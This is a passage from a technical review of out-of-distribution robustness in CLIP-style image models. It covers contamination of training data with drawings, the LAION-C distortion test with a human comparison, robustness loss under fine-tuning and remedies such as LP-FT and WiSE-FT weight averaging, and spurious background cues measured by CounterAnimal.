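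The later paper goes further and concludes that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion" of OOD generalization. Its own results do not support so broad a conclusion. On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the photographs-only model had about the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION data. Drawings in the training data therefore do not explain CLIP's gains on new photographs and unusual viewpoints. Web photographs may cover those viewpoints better than ImageNet does, but the group did not build a filter for viewpoint, and the boundaries of such a category would be much harder to define.

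Some doubts also remain about renditions. The filter did not control which objects appear in the photographs and which in the renditions, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from objects that people draw more often than they photograph. The many ambiguous images in a random LAION sample cannot be the main cause of its higher score, because the mixtures of clear photographs and clear renditions did just as well. Leftover errors in the filter probably make the drop look smaller than it is. At 98% precision, about a million of the 57 million supposed photographs could be something else, and any drawings among them would make the 17.81% score too high.

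The larger uncertainty is whether these results hold at greater scale. The photographs-only model was about 0.4 times as accurate as its counterpart on most rendition tests. This ratio hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training images, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues conjecture that it would hold for larger datasets too. OpenAI's CLIP used about seven times as many images as the largest of these training sets, and the Perception Encoder models of 2025 used about forty times as many. Because the ratio was stable over a fourteenfold increase, there is decent evidence that it would hold at CLIP's scale, but weaker evidence that it would hold for billions of images. The experiments also used one fairly small image encoder. As far as these studies show, nobody has yet published the same test with billions of photographs and no drawings.

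### From sketches of cats to sketches of dogs

The 2023 study left open whether a model trained on photographs of dogs and sketches of cats can recognise a sketch of a dog. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, using smaller datasets where they could control the objects and styles. They trained CLIP models mainly on photographs and added images from DomainNet, a collection of photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, quick doodles and sketches of the same 345 classes. They kept the total number of images similar and always tested on sketches of the same classes.

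| Training images added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5 |
| Sketches of other DomainNet classes | 19.2 |
| Sketches of objects that are not possible answers in the test | 27.1 |
| Four other styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
| Four other styles and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1 |
| Four other styles and sketches of objects that are not possible answers | 36.9 |
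| Four other styles and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3 |

Training on clip art, paintings and other non-photographic images raised CLIP's accuracy on sketches by 10.6 points, even though the training data contained no sketches. This is better evidence for the value of diversity than Fang and colleagues had, because only the styles varied. It also shows that CLIP can apply some of what it learns to a new style. But the model still scored 14.2 points below one trained on sketches of the tested classes.

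Training on sketches of some classes could fail to improve accuracy on sketches of other classes, or slightly reduce it. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model learned a shortcut. If every training sketch shows one of a certain group of classes, the model can learn to assign any sketch to that group, which leads to errors on test sketches of other classes. To check, they replaced these training sketches with sketches of objects that were not possible answers in the test. Accuracy rose by about 8 or 9 points, as expected if the model had been using the shortcut.

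This helps explain why CLIP lost so little accuracy in 2023. The sketches left after the deletion showed many kinds of objects, and the data still contained paintings and cartoons. Under these conditions, models in the controlled experiments applied what they had learned about a style to new objects. The match is only suggestive, because the models in those experiments were much smaller and less accurate than the ones trained on LAION.

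Quick doodles were an exception, as CLIP failed to generalise to them even when it had trained on all the other styles. Kempf and colleagues found that the model's internal processing of doodles had little in common with its processing of other styles. A quick doodle shares fewer visual features with a painting than a careful sketch does, so a model trained on a diverse collection can still fail to generalise to some styles.

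### Distortions invented for the purpose

If familiarity fully explained the robustness of web-trained models, they should do badly on images unlike anything on the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tried to make such images for *LAION-C*. They grouped photographs from the ImageNet validation set into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, and applied six distortions at five levels of intensity. The distortions are synthetic, so LAION-C is not a test of natural shift.

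The group gave three reasons to believe that the distortions were new to web-trained models. Searches of LAION easily turned up images with the blur, noise and weather effects of the older synthetic test, ImageNet-C. Models scored much lower on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C. By a standard measure of the distance between two collections of images, LAION-C was about 70 from LAION, while ImageNet-C was about 40. None of this proves that the distortions are absent from the web. Models may score low only because a distortion is severe. The code for one distortion, Glitched, builds on a public program for making glitch art, so milder versions are probably online.

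Li and colleagues compared 58 models with 19 people, who completed 11,400 trials in a darkened laboratory. People saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose one of the 16 classes. The practice rounds used different distortions so people could not get used to the ones in the test. The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over the five levels, with the best human and the best model chosen separately for each distortion.

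| Distortion | What it does | Average person | Best person | Best model | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 28.0 |
| Glitched | Shifts strips of the image and its colour channels | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 20.8 |
| Vertical Lines | Redraws the image as short, bent lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 18.8 |
| Geometric Shapes | Covers the image with circles, squares and stars | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 21.2 |
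| Stickers | Covers the image with small pieces of other pictures | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 7.0 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 23.4 |

The best models and the best people scored about the same on the first three distortions, but the models scored much higher on the last three. The best single model, from the EVA family, averaged 67.5%, while the best human scores averaged 55.2%. ResNet-50, trained only on ImageNet, averaged 19.9%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, multimodal language models from 2024, reached 54.1% and 50.2%, above the average person's 47.0%.

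These results count against the idea that familiarity with the test conditions fully explains the newer models' higher scores. ResNet-50 and the best models were all trained on ordinary photographs of these objects, and presumably none were trained on many pictures with these distortions, yet their scores differed by almost 50 points. Something in the newer models' design, training or data helped them handle distortions that nobody had prepared them for. LAION-C does not show which of these made the difference, because the models differ in all three.

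The lead on covered objects should be interpreted more cautiously. On average, the Stickers distortion hides about 66% of the object at its mildest and 92% at its strongest. Li and colleagues suspect that models then classify the picture by the background that remains. A model that infers a boat from a strip of water would score well on this test but fail on a boat in a car park. The pattern of errors also supports this suspicion. Agreement beyond chance between models and people about which images are hard was mostly between 0.15 and 0.45, on a scale where 1 means identical errors.

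Training may also have made covered images more familiar to some models. Some image models learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures, and the researchers suggest that this helps them handle occlusion. Their results partly support this. On Stickers, four EVA and BEiT models trained this way scored between 34.6% and 53.4%, while no other pure image model with published scores exceeded 24.6%. On Geometric Shapes, however, the two BEiT models scored below 12%, so the training did not help with every kind of covering.

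LAION-C also provides little direct evidence about how models perform on images from new hospitals or new camera locations. Taori and colleagues had found that robustness to synthetic changes poorly predicted robustness on newly collected photographs. The test shows that large pretrained models can handle some unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't show how many of the unfamiliar inputs in real use are of that kind.

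### Whether coverage counts as robustness

Many users have no reason to care whether a test was unfamiliar to the model. A museum that wants to sort its drawings needs a model that recognises drawings, whether or not the model learned from millions of them. On this view, domain contamination is just training on the right data. If developers can collect examples of every condition in which people will use a model, distribution shift stops being a practical problem, even if generalization to new conditions remains as hard as ever.

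In the 2024 experiments, replacing 13 million of 57 million photographs with renditions raised accuracy on renditions by 23 points and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point. The more photographs a model had trained on, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given accuracy on drawings. CLIP kept most of its advantage on sketches when trained without close look-alikes of the test images, so the benefit of covering a style in training is not just memorisation. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* also treats the knowledge that CLIP gains from varied styles as worth keeping.

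A 2025 paper on adapting CLIP to new domains warns that forcing the model to ignore style altogether could make it forget useful features it learned from diverse images.

Relying on coverage requires someone to foresee what to cover. OpenAI's developers unintentionally left handwritten digits out of CLIP's training data, and learned of the gap only because a test for it existed. The number of combinations to cover also grows quickly. DomainNet's 345 classes in six styles make 2,070 combinations, and adding five kinds of weather would make 10,350. A model does not need examples of every combination, because some knowledge transfers from one style or object to another. But Kempf and colleagues found that this transfer is incomplete, and that the number of examples needed to close the remaining gap tends to grow linearly. No examples exist yet for a scanner that no hospital has installed, and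 even the web has few examples of rare concepts.

Coverage also makes a test less useful for measuring generalization. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large web-trained model on ImageNet pictures with their six distortions, its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic and from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines, while its accuracy on undistorted pictures fell by only 0.6 points. Fine-tuning could therefore help a developer who needs a model to recognize mosaic images. But a high score on LAION-C would then no longer indicate how the model handles unfamiliar distortions, so the group asks developers not to train on the dataset. If a company keeps its training data private, outsiders cannot check whether a high score reflects generalization or coverage.

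## How fine-tuning loses robustness, and how much can be kept

Zero-shot models are often not accurate enough for a particular task, so developers usually fine-tune them on labelled examples of that task. CLIP lost most of its effective robustness when Radford and colleagues trained only a new last layer on top of the frozen image encoder. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) also trained the encoder, and the loss was larger. The table shows the best CLIP model's accuracy in per cent.

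| Part trained on ImageNet | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | Average of the five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 69.1 | 77.7 | 73.4 |
| Last layer | 85.2 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 58.7 | 67.2 | 76.1 | 72.6 |
| Encoder and last layer | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 68.6 |

On ImageNetV2 the fine-tuned model is more accurate than the zero-shot one, but only as much as its higher ImageNet score predicts. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, give the line for ordinary ImageNet models as

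logit(ImageNetV2) = 0.9225 · logit(ImageNet) − 0.4896

This predicts 64.7% on ImageNetV2 for the zero-shot model, so that model has 5.8 points of effective robustness. It predicts 76.9% for the fully fine-tuned model, whose effective robustness is therefore −0.1 points.

Part of this fall may come from using ImageNet as the ID test, which favours models trained on it. But that does not explain why accuracy on ImageNet-A fell by 12 points.

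### Effective robustness during training

Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness after every pass through the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on CIFAR-10 and JFT-pretrained networks on ImageNet. JFT is a Google collection of 300 million labelled images. Effective robustness rose until partway through fine-tuning, then declined. Networks trained from random weights never had significant effective robustness.

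Accuracy on both the ID and the OOD tests kept rising while effective robustness declined, so a developer watching either accuracy would have missed the decline. In Wortsman and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, OOD accuracy was lower after fine-tuning than before. The results probably differ because CLIP already had a working classifier before fine-tuning, whereas networks with a new, untrained last layer start with very low accuracy.

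By the end of training on ImageNet, models had no effective robustness left on ImageNetV2 but kept some on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Changing the learning rate, loss function or optimisation method did not alter this pattern, nor did training only the last layer.

The peak rose with the share of JFT used in pretraining and then levelled off, perhaps because every model trained for the same number of steps. It was also higher after pretraining on larger and more diverse datasets, although size and diversity increased together in that comparison. When Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned on only 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, the hardest images gave more effective robustness than the easiest, but lower final accuracy than a random selection. They suggest that hard images may be more diverse, or may resemble those in the shifted test set, which is itself somewhat harder.

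They also used a JFT model zero-shot by matching JFT's classes to ImageNet's by hand. It was about 5 points less accurate than CLIP on ImageNet but had as much effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Because the model had learned from labels rather than captions, this result supports Fang and colleagues' view that captions were not essential.

Robust models also make different mistakes from ordinary ones. Every ordinary ImageNet model in the comparison misclassified the same 4.8% of the ImageNet test images. The best JFT model, at its peak during fine-tuning, got 10% of these right, and zero-shot CLIP got about 8%. The 237 images the JFT model got right came from 198 classes, and the researchers found no pattern when they looked through them. By the end of fine-tuning, the JFT model's mistakes overlapped with those of the ordinary models about as much as the ordinary models' mistakes overlapped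 with each other.

Andreassen and colleagues found that reducing how much a small network forgot from pretraining did not help it stay robust during fine-tuning. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, which lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 69% to 39%. When they mixed ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data, the network kept 63% accuracy on ImageNet but had no more effective robustness than without them. Two other remedies, keeping the old set of classes and changing the order of easy and hard examples, also failed.

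### Feature distortion

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, proposed a mechanism for this loss of robustness, using a simplified network in which a matrix B turns an input x into features Bx, and a last layer v turns the features into an answer, v·Bx. Pretraining has produced a good B, but v usually starts at random or at zero. Fine-tuning adjusts both at once, and changes B only along directions in which the fine-tuning inputs vary.

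In a made-up example, the input is two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the right answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The pretrained model already computes the feature x₁ + x₂, so the last layer only has to multiply it by 2. In every fine-tuning example, x₂ is 0.

If only the last layer is trained, v settles at 2 and the model is correct for every input. If all the weights are trained and v starts at 0, then v and the feature's weight on x₁, which starts at 1, grow together until their product is 2. Gradient descent in very small steps keeps the difference between their squares constant, so v stops at about 1.25 and the weight on x₁ at about 1.60. The weight on x₂ stays at 1 because no training example involved x₂. The model then computes 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which is correct on data like the training data but gives 1.25 instead of 2 when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1.

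Stopping early does not help, because v never gets above 1.25 during training. Starting with v = 2 preserves the features, because the model then has no error to correct. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend training the last layer first and then the whole network, a procedure they call LP-FT.

They tested the two-step method on ten shifts, including four ImageNet shifts for which they used a mid-sized CLIP model. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) lists the method's scores on those four. All figures are percentages.

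| Training | ID average | OOD average, ten shifts | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 85.1 | 59.3 | 71.5 | 52.4 | 40.5 | 27.8 |
| Last layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 | 69.7 | 70.6 | 46.4 | 45.7 |
| Last layer, then whole network | 85.7 | 68.9 | 71.6 | 72.9 | 48.4 | 49.1 |

The two-step model and the ordinary fine-tuned one both reach 81.7% on ImageNet, so any gap between them on the shifted tests is a difference in effective robustness. The gap is 20.5 points on ImageNet-R and 21.3 on ImageNet-A, but only 0.1 on ImageNetV2. The averages depend somewhat on DomainNet, where models trained on sketches had to classify images in other styles. Without DomainNet, the OOD advantage of training only the last layer shrinks from 6.9 to 5.0 points.

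The evidence for the mechanism is mixed. As predicted, ordinary fine-tuning was less accurate OOD than last-layer training, even when Kumar and colleagues used OOD data to choose when to stop (61.3% against 67.1%). They also measured how far fine-tuning moved the features of animal pictures. In the simplified model, features outside the training directions do not move at all, but in the real network the OOD features moved nearly as far as the ID ones (0.0167 against 0.0188). With the two-step method, both moved about a twentieth as far.

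A poor starting point for the last layer cannot fully explain the loss of robustness either. Wortsman and colleagues started from CLIP's zero-shot classifier, which was 76.6% accurate, and full fine-tuning still lowered accuracy on the shifted tests by 4.8 points. Kumar and colleagues also limit their claim to cases with good pretrained features and large shifts. On CIFAR-10.1, which closely replicates CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning reached 92.3% accuracy and last-layer training only 82.7%.

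### Averaging the weights

The method of Wortsman and colleagues, WiSE-FT, leaves fine-tuning as it is and afterwards averages the result with the original model. If θ₀ stands for the weights of the zero-shot model and θ₁ for those of the fine-tuned one, the new weights are

θ = (1 − a) · θ₀ + a · θ₁

where a is a number between 0 and 1. The result is a single network, so it costs no more to run than either of the two. The table gives the results for the best CLIP model. Its last two columns follow from the ImageNetV2 line above.

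| a | ImageNet (%) | Average of five shifts (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNetV2 predicted (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 76.6 | 73.4 | 70.5 | 64.7 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 | 79.5 | 77.7 | 1.8 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 86.2 | 68.6 | 76.8 | 76.9 | −0.1 |

If accuracy changed in proportion to a, the halfway model would score 81.4% on ImageNet and 71.0% on the shifted tests. It scores more than 5 points higher on both. On a plot of OOD against ID accuracy, the path between the two original models therefore curves outwards, towards higher accuracy on both, and the halfway model beats both originals on both measures. Choosing the best a for the shifted tests would add only another half point, so Wortsman and colleagues recommend a = 0.5 when nothing more is known about the task.

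How much robustness averaging keeps depends on the measure. The averaged model is 3.5 points more accurate than the zero-shot model on the shifted tests. But on ImageNetV2 it keeps only 1.8 of the zero-shot model's 5.8 points of effective robustness. Effective robustness must have shrunk on ImageNet-R too, because accuracy there rose by only 0.4 points while ImageNet accuracy rose by 10. For most users, accuracy on the shifted tests matters more than effective robustness.

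It is surprising that averaging the weights works, because averaging two networks trained from different random starting points gives a network no better than chance. Fine-tuning apparently stays close enough to the starting weights that accuracy remains high all the way between the zero-shot and fine-tuned models, but Wortsman and colleagues leave open why. When fine-tuning changes only the last layer, the result is easier to understand, because averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the two models' outputs. The zero-shot model is more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned one on ImageNet, so the average tends to follow whichever model is better on a given image.

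Averaging also protects against a poor choice of learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model at two learning rates. The models differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on the shifted tests. A developer with only ID data could not have told which was more robust. With WiSE-FT, even the higher learning rate gave good results on both ImageNet and the shifted tests.

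Averaging also helps models other than CLIP. For BASIC, Google's larger model, it raised accuracy on the ImageNet shifts by over 7 points compared with fine-tuning alone, and ImageNet accuracy by 0.4. It helped a model pretrained on JFT's labels by less (2.2 points). Averaging also helped on other shifts, including satellite and camera-trap images. In the lecture *Distribution shift, multimodal models*, Schmidt (2023), one of the method's developers, says the team did its experiments on small models, and the method then worked on OpenAI's full-scale model at the first attempt.

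WiSE-FT needs a pretrained model that can already do the task zero-shot, and fine-tuned weights that are not too far from the pretrained ones. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* describes a training method that may move the weights too far for averaging to work well. The paper's solution is to train the new model to imitate the outputs of a WiSE-FT model.

### Fine-tuning with the pretraining loss

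Ordinary fine-tuning replaces CLIP's contrastive loss with the standard classification loss. *Finetune like you pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) keeps the contrastive loss. Its method, FLYP, turns each label into a caption such as "a photo of a small banana" and continues training both encoders on the resulting image-caption pairs.

With a mid-sized CLIP model, FLYP beat ordinary fine-tuning by an average of 4.2 points over seven shifts, including the five ImageNet shifts, and by 1.8 points on in-distribution data. It beat the two-step method by more than a point on both the shifts and in-distribution data. Averaging the weights improved FLYP further.

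Goyal and colleagues could not explain the gain. Training both encoders on the same captions worked worse with the classification loss than with the contrastive loss. If a batch contains two pictures of bananas, the contrastive loss counts each picture's caption as wrong for the other. This seems like a flaw, but correcting it lowered accuracy.

Keeping the pretraining loss during fine-tuning does not by itself preserve robustness. Google fine-tuned BASIC with a contrastive loss, and weight averaging still recovered over 7 points. In a later comparison by other researchers, FLYP helped some CLIP models much more than others.

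### Penalising changes in the model's answers

That comparison is part of Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*. Several methods keep the fine-tuned model's weights or features close to the original ones. Yuan and colleagues argue that what should stay close is the function the model computes, meaning its answers to given inputs. Fine-tuning data contain no OOD images, so they make substitutes by distorting the training images. If x̃ is a distorted copy of image x, f₀ the original model and f the one in training, they minimise

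classification loss + λ₁ · mean |f(x̃) − f₀(x̃)|² + λ₂ · mean KL( f(x) ‖ f(x̃) )

The second term penalises answers that differ from the original model's on distorted images. The third uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, to penalise answers that change when the image is distorted. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch for four CLIP models, named by their image encoders.

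| Image encoder | Zero-shot | Ordinary fine-tuning | FLYP | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 72.0 | 67.4 | 72.8 | 74.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 59.4 | 54.1 | 56.3 | 63.0 |
| ViT-B/32 | 49.8 | 45.4 | 46.5 | 52.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 43.6 | 41.6 | 41.1 | 46.3 |

This was the only one of the eight fine-tuning methods compared that beat the zero-shot average with every encoder. The improvement comes from ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch. All four fine-tuned models remain 1 to 3 points below their zero-shot versions on ImageNet-R, perhaps because distorted photographs are a poor substitute for drawings. Measured against the line above, their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is only 0.4 to 1.4 points, compared with 5.6 to 6.4 for the zero-shot models. So their higher ImageNet accuracy predicts most of their gain on that test.

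The margin over ordinary fine-tuning may also be overstated, because Yuan and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, at which Wortsman and colleagues had found ordinary fine-tuning especially fragile. A few figures differ between the paper's tables. For example, the largest model's zero-shot ImageNet accuracy is 72.55% in one and 75.55% in another. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, as WiSE-FT does, further improved results for the three smaller encoders, so the penalty and WiSE-FT seem to preserve partly different things.

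### Multimodal language models

All these experiments fine-tuned image classifiers, so they do not measure the effect of adapting a multimodal language model to a narrow task such as reading one hospital's scans. There is some reason to expect a similar loss. Awadalla and colleagues found that question-answering models fully fine-tuned on one dataset were less robust than models used zero-shot. Wortsman and colleagues also cite work by Hewitt and others in which fine-tuning text-generating models led to similar trade-offs, and averaging the outputs of two models reduced them.

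A multimodal language model answers in words and can keep its existing output layer, so it avoids the untrained last layer in Kumar and colleagues' theory. But keeping the output layer probably doesn't protect robustness enough, because CLIP lost robustness even when fine-tuning began from its own zero-shot classifier. The loss in multimodal language models could still be quite different from CLIP's, because they are much larger and their pretraining covers many more tasks.

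## Misleading cues that more pretraining does not remove

Weight averaging and similar methods can only keep robustness that pretraining provided, and on some shifts pretraining provides almost none. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, compared 55 pretrained models, all fine-tuned on ImageNet, with 78 models trained on ImageNet alone. Some of the pretrained models had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch. On ImageNetV2, none had more than 1.80 points of effective robustness, although the largest had a billion parameters and was pretrained on 2 billion image-text pairs.

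Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a model can fail on new data. Its task data may lack coverage of the new inputs, as when a model trained on daytime photographs is used at night. Or it may have learned a spurious feature, a misleading cue that stops working in use. Such a cue can cause errors even when every kind of input appeared in training, because a combination that was rare there, such as a dog indoors, may become common. As a rule of thumb, they propose that pretraining helps with missing coverage but not with misleading cues.

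### A cow on sand and a cow at night

Their argument uses logistic regression, a classifier with one weight per input feature. With x for the input, y = 1 or −1 for the label and w for the weights, training minimises

Σ log(1 + exp(−y · w·x))

Suppose that the training inputs vary only within a subspace W of all possible inputs, and that the loss has a minimum. Gradient descent from the starting weights w_init then ends at

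ŵ = w* + (the part of w_init perpendicular to W)

where w* lies in W and depends only on the training data. As in the simplified network of Kumar and colleagues, training cannot change the weights in a direction in which the inputs never vary. Within W, training reaches the same weights from any start. Pretraining enters this model only through w_init, so it affects predictions only for inputs that lie partly outside W.

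In an invented example, a model classifies pictures of cows (y = 1) and camels (y = −1), with equal numbers of each. Feature x₁ is 1 if the animal's shape looks more like a cow and −1 if it looks more like a camel, and is correct in 80% of pictures. Feature x₂ is 1 for grass and −1 for sand, and matches the animal in 95% of pictures. Feature x₃ is 1 at night and 0 by day. If errors in shape and background are independent, the best weights are w₁ = ln(0.80/0.20) ≈ 1.39 and w₂ = ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94. Every training picture shows a daytime scene, so x₃ is always 0 and its weight w₃ keeps its starting value.

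A cow on sand by day scores 1.39 − 2.94 = −1.55, so the model classifies it as a camel. The background always outweighs the shape, and no choice of starting weights changes this. A cow on grass at night scores 4.33 + w₃, so the model also classifies it as a camel if w₃ started at −5, but gets it right if pretraining on other pictures had already set w₃ to 0.

The theorem assumes fixed features, but pretraining a neural network changes them. If pretraining made the shape readable in 97% of pictures, w₁ would rise to 3.48 and the model would recognise the cow on sand. So the theorem does not rule out that pretraining can overcome a misleading cue. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite work on text by Tu and others, who argue that pretrained models sometimes overcome such cues by generalising better from the few training examples that contradict them.

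### Testing the rule

Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet in four ways. Two of the alterations added nothing to the test images that was absent from training. In one, a colour tint was correlated with the class only in the training images, and in the other, the frequency of each class changed. The remaining two introduced random tints or upside-down pictures at test time. Fine-tuned versions of CLIP and another pretrained model had close to zero effective robustness when the test images contained nothing new, however strong the researchers made the bias, but they had significant effective robustness to the new tints and upside-down pictures.

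For natural shifts, the researchers trained a classifier to tell ImageNet pictures from those in a shifted test set, then used it to split each test set into images that could pass for ImageNet pictures and images that could not. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, pretrained models' effective robustness was much higher on the images that could not pass. On ImageNetV2 it was low on both groups, perhaps because the images there are harder rather than unfamiliar. These results are weaker evidence than the synthetic experiments, because an image that could pass for an ImageNet picture may not contain a misleading cue.

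A third experiment tested models on satellite images from later years than the training data. It measured worst-group accuracy, which here means accuracy in the region where the model does worst. Starting from CLIP and retraining the last layer on data balanced across regions each gave some effective robustness, and combining them gave more than either alone. The two methods also corrected largely different images, as one would expect if they address different failures.

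In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. A CLIP model fine-tuned on all of CelebA to recognise blond hair had very little effective robustness, measured by accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of sex and hair colour. Cohen-Wang and colleagues built a small set from photographs of women, pairing each with an edited copy in which only the hair colour had changed. The same CLIP model was accurate and much more robust when fine-tuned on just 64 of these images. Models trained from scratch on such pairs also became robust, but needed many more images to reach similar accuracy. The small set contained no men, so the fine-tuned model had to rely on pretraining to handle them.

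This remedy works only if developers know which cue to remove. Using CLIP zero-shot avoids the biases of the task data, but the model keeps the biases it learned from web data.

### Cues learned from the web

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a test for such biases. They collected recent animal photographs from iNaturalist, where people share wildlife observations, and removed unclear pictures. They labelled the backgrounds by hand and ran a CLIP model trained on 400 million LAION image-text pairs. They kept an animal if the model's accuracy differed by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, the easy group contains photographs with the background on which the model did best, and the hard group contains those with the background on which it did worst. The test covers 45 animals,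 with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass.

Wang and colleagues used a CLIP model to select the photographs, so the test could be biased against CLIP. They repeated the procedure with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and called the result CounterAnimal-I. The table shows accuracy in per cent and drops in percentage points.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop | Drop on CounterAnimal-I |
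|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (selected CounterAnimal) | LAION, 400 million | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 | 16.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 | 12.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI, 400 million | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 | 14.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp, strictly filtered | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 | 11.8 |
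| ResNet-50 (selected CounterAnimal-I) | ImageNet | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 | 12.7 |

OpenAI's model drops 5 points more on CounterAnimal than the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16, which is about as accurate on the easy photographs, but 4 points less on CounterAnimal-I, which was selected using an ImageNet model. CounterAnimal therefore cannot show that CLIP relies on misleading cues more than ImageNet models do. Wang and colleagues interpret the reversal as evidence that the two kinds of training data contain different cues, which is plausible. Using a model to select the photographs also exaggerates that model's bias. When they replaced their single phrase, "A photo of" and the animal's name, with an average over 80 phrases, the selecting model's drop fell from 30.2 to 23.5 points. But every CLIP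 model in the table also loses at least 11 points on CounterAnimal-I, so selection against CLIP does not fully explain the drops.

More data from the same source made little difference. For the ViT-B/16 encoder, going from 400 million to 2 billion LAION pairs reduced the accuracy drop on hard photographs from 20.9 to 20.0 points. Larger models and better-filtered data helped more, but part of that improvement comes with higher overall accuracy. If the gap between easy and hard photographs had stayed constant on the logit scale, the drop would still have shrunk from 20.0 points for the ViT-B/16 encoder to 13.0 for the largest one, compared with the 10.6 actually observed. Wang and colleagues report that the advantages of model size and data quality also hold for effective robustness.

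They also prove that CLIP's training loss does not always protect against misleading backgrounds. The proof uses the simplified linear setting in which Xue and colleagues had shown that detailed captions can help, but gives the background a stronger signal than the animal. If the background's signal is at least 1.5 times as strong as the animal's, and the background nearly always matches the animal in training, accuracy on misleading backgrounds is at most about 50%. The two proofs are compatible because they assume different strengths for the background signal. In an experiment on pictures with coloured backgrounds, fine-tuning CLIP with its own training loss made it no more robust than ordinary fine-tuning did, even when the captions named the colour.

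### Whether the background is to blame

A polar bear on grass may differ from one on snow in pose, distance or visibility as well as in background. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) therefore examined which parts of each picture CLIP used. Its method groups similar patches of the image, hides one group at a time from the model, and measures how far the similarity between picture and label falls. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but background-driven errors made up nearly the same small proportion in both groups (6.23% and 7.26%). Most errors were confusions between similar-looking animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) similarly found that, for two of the stronger CLIP models, isolating the animal from its surroundings left the gap between easy and hard photographs almost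 unchanged.

These results show that CounterAnimal's accuracy drops are a poor measure of how much a model relies on the background, but not that the reliance is small. If a model uses mainly the animal's features and they fit jaguar and cheetah about equally well, the grass may still determine which label it outputs. When that label is wrong, the method of Agarwal and colleagues would probably attribute the error to the animal.

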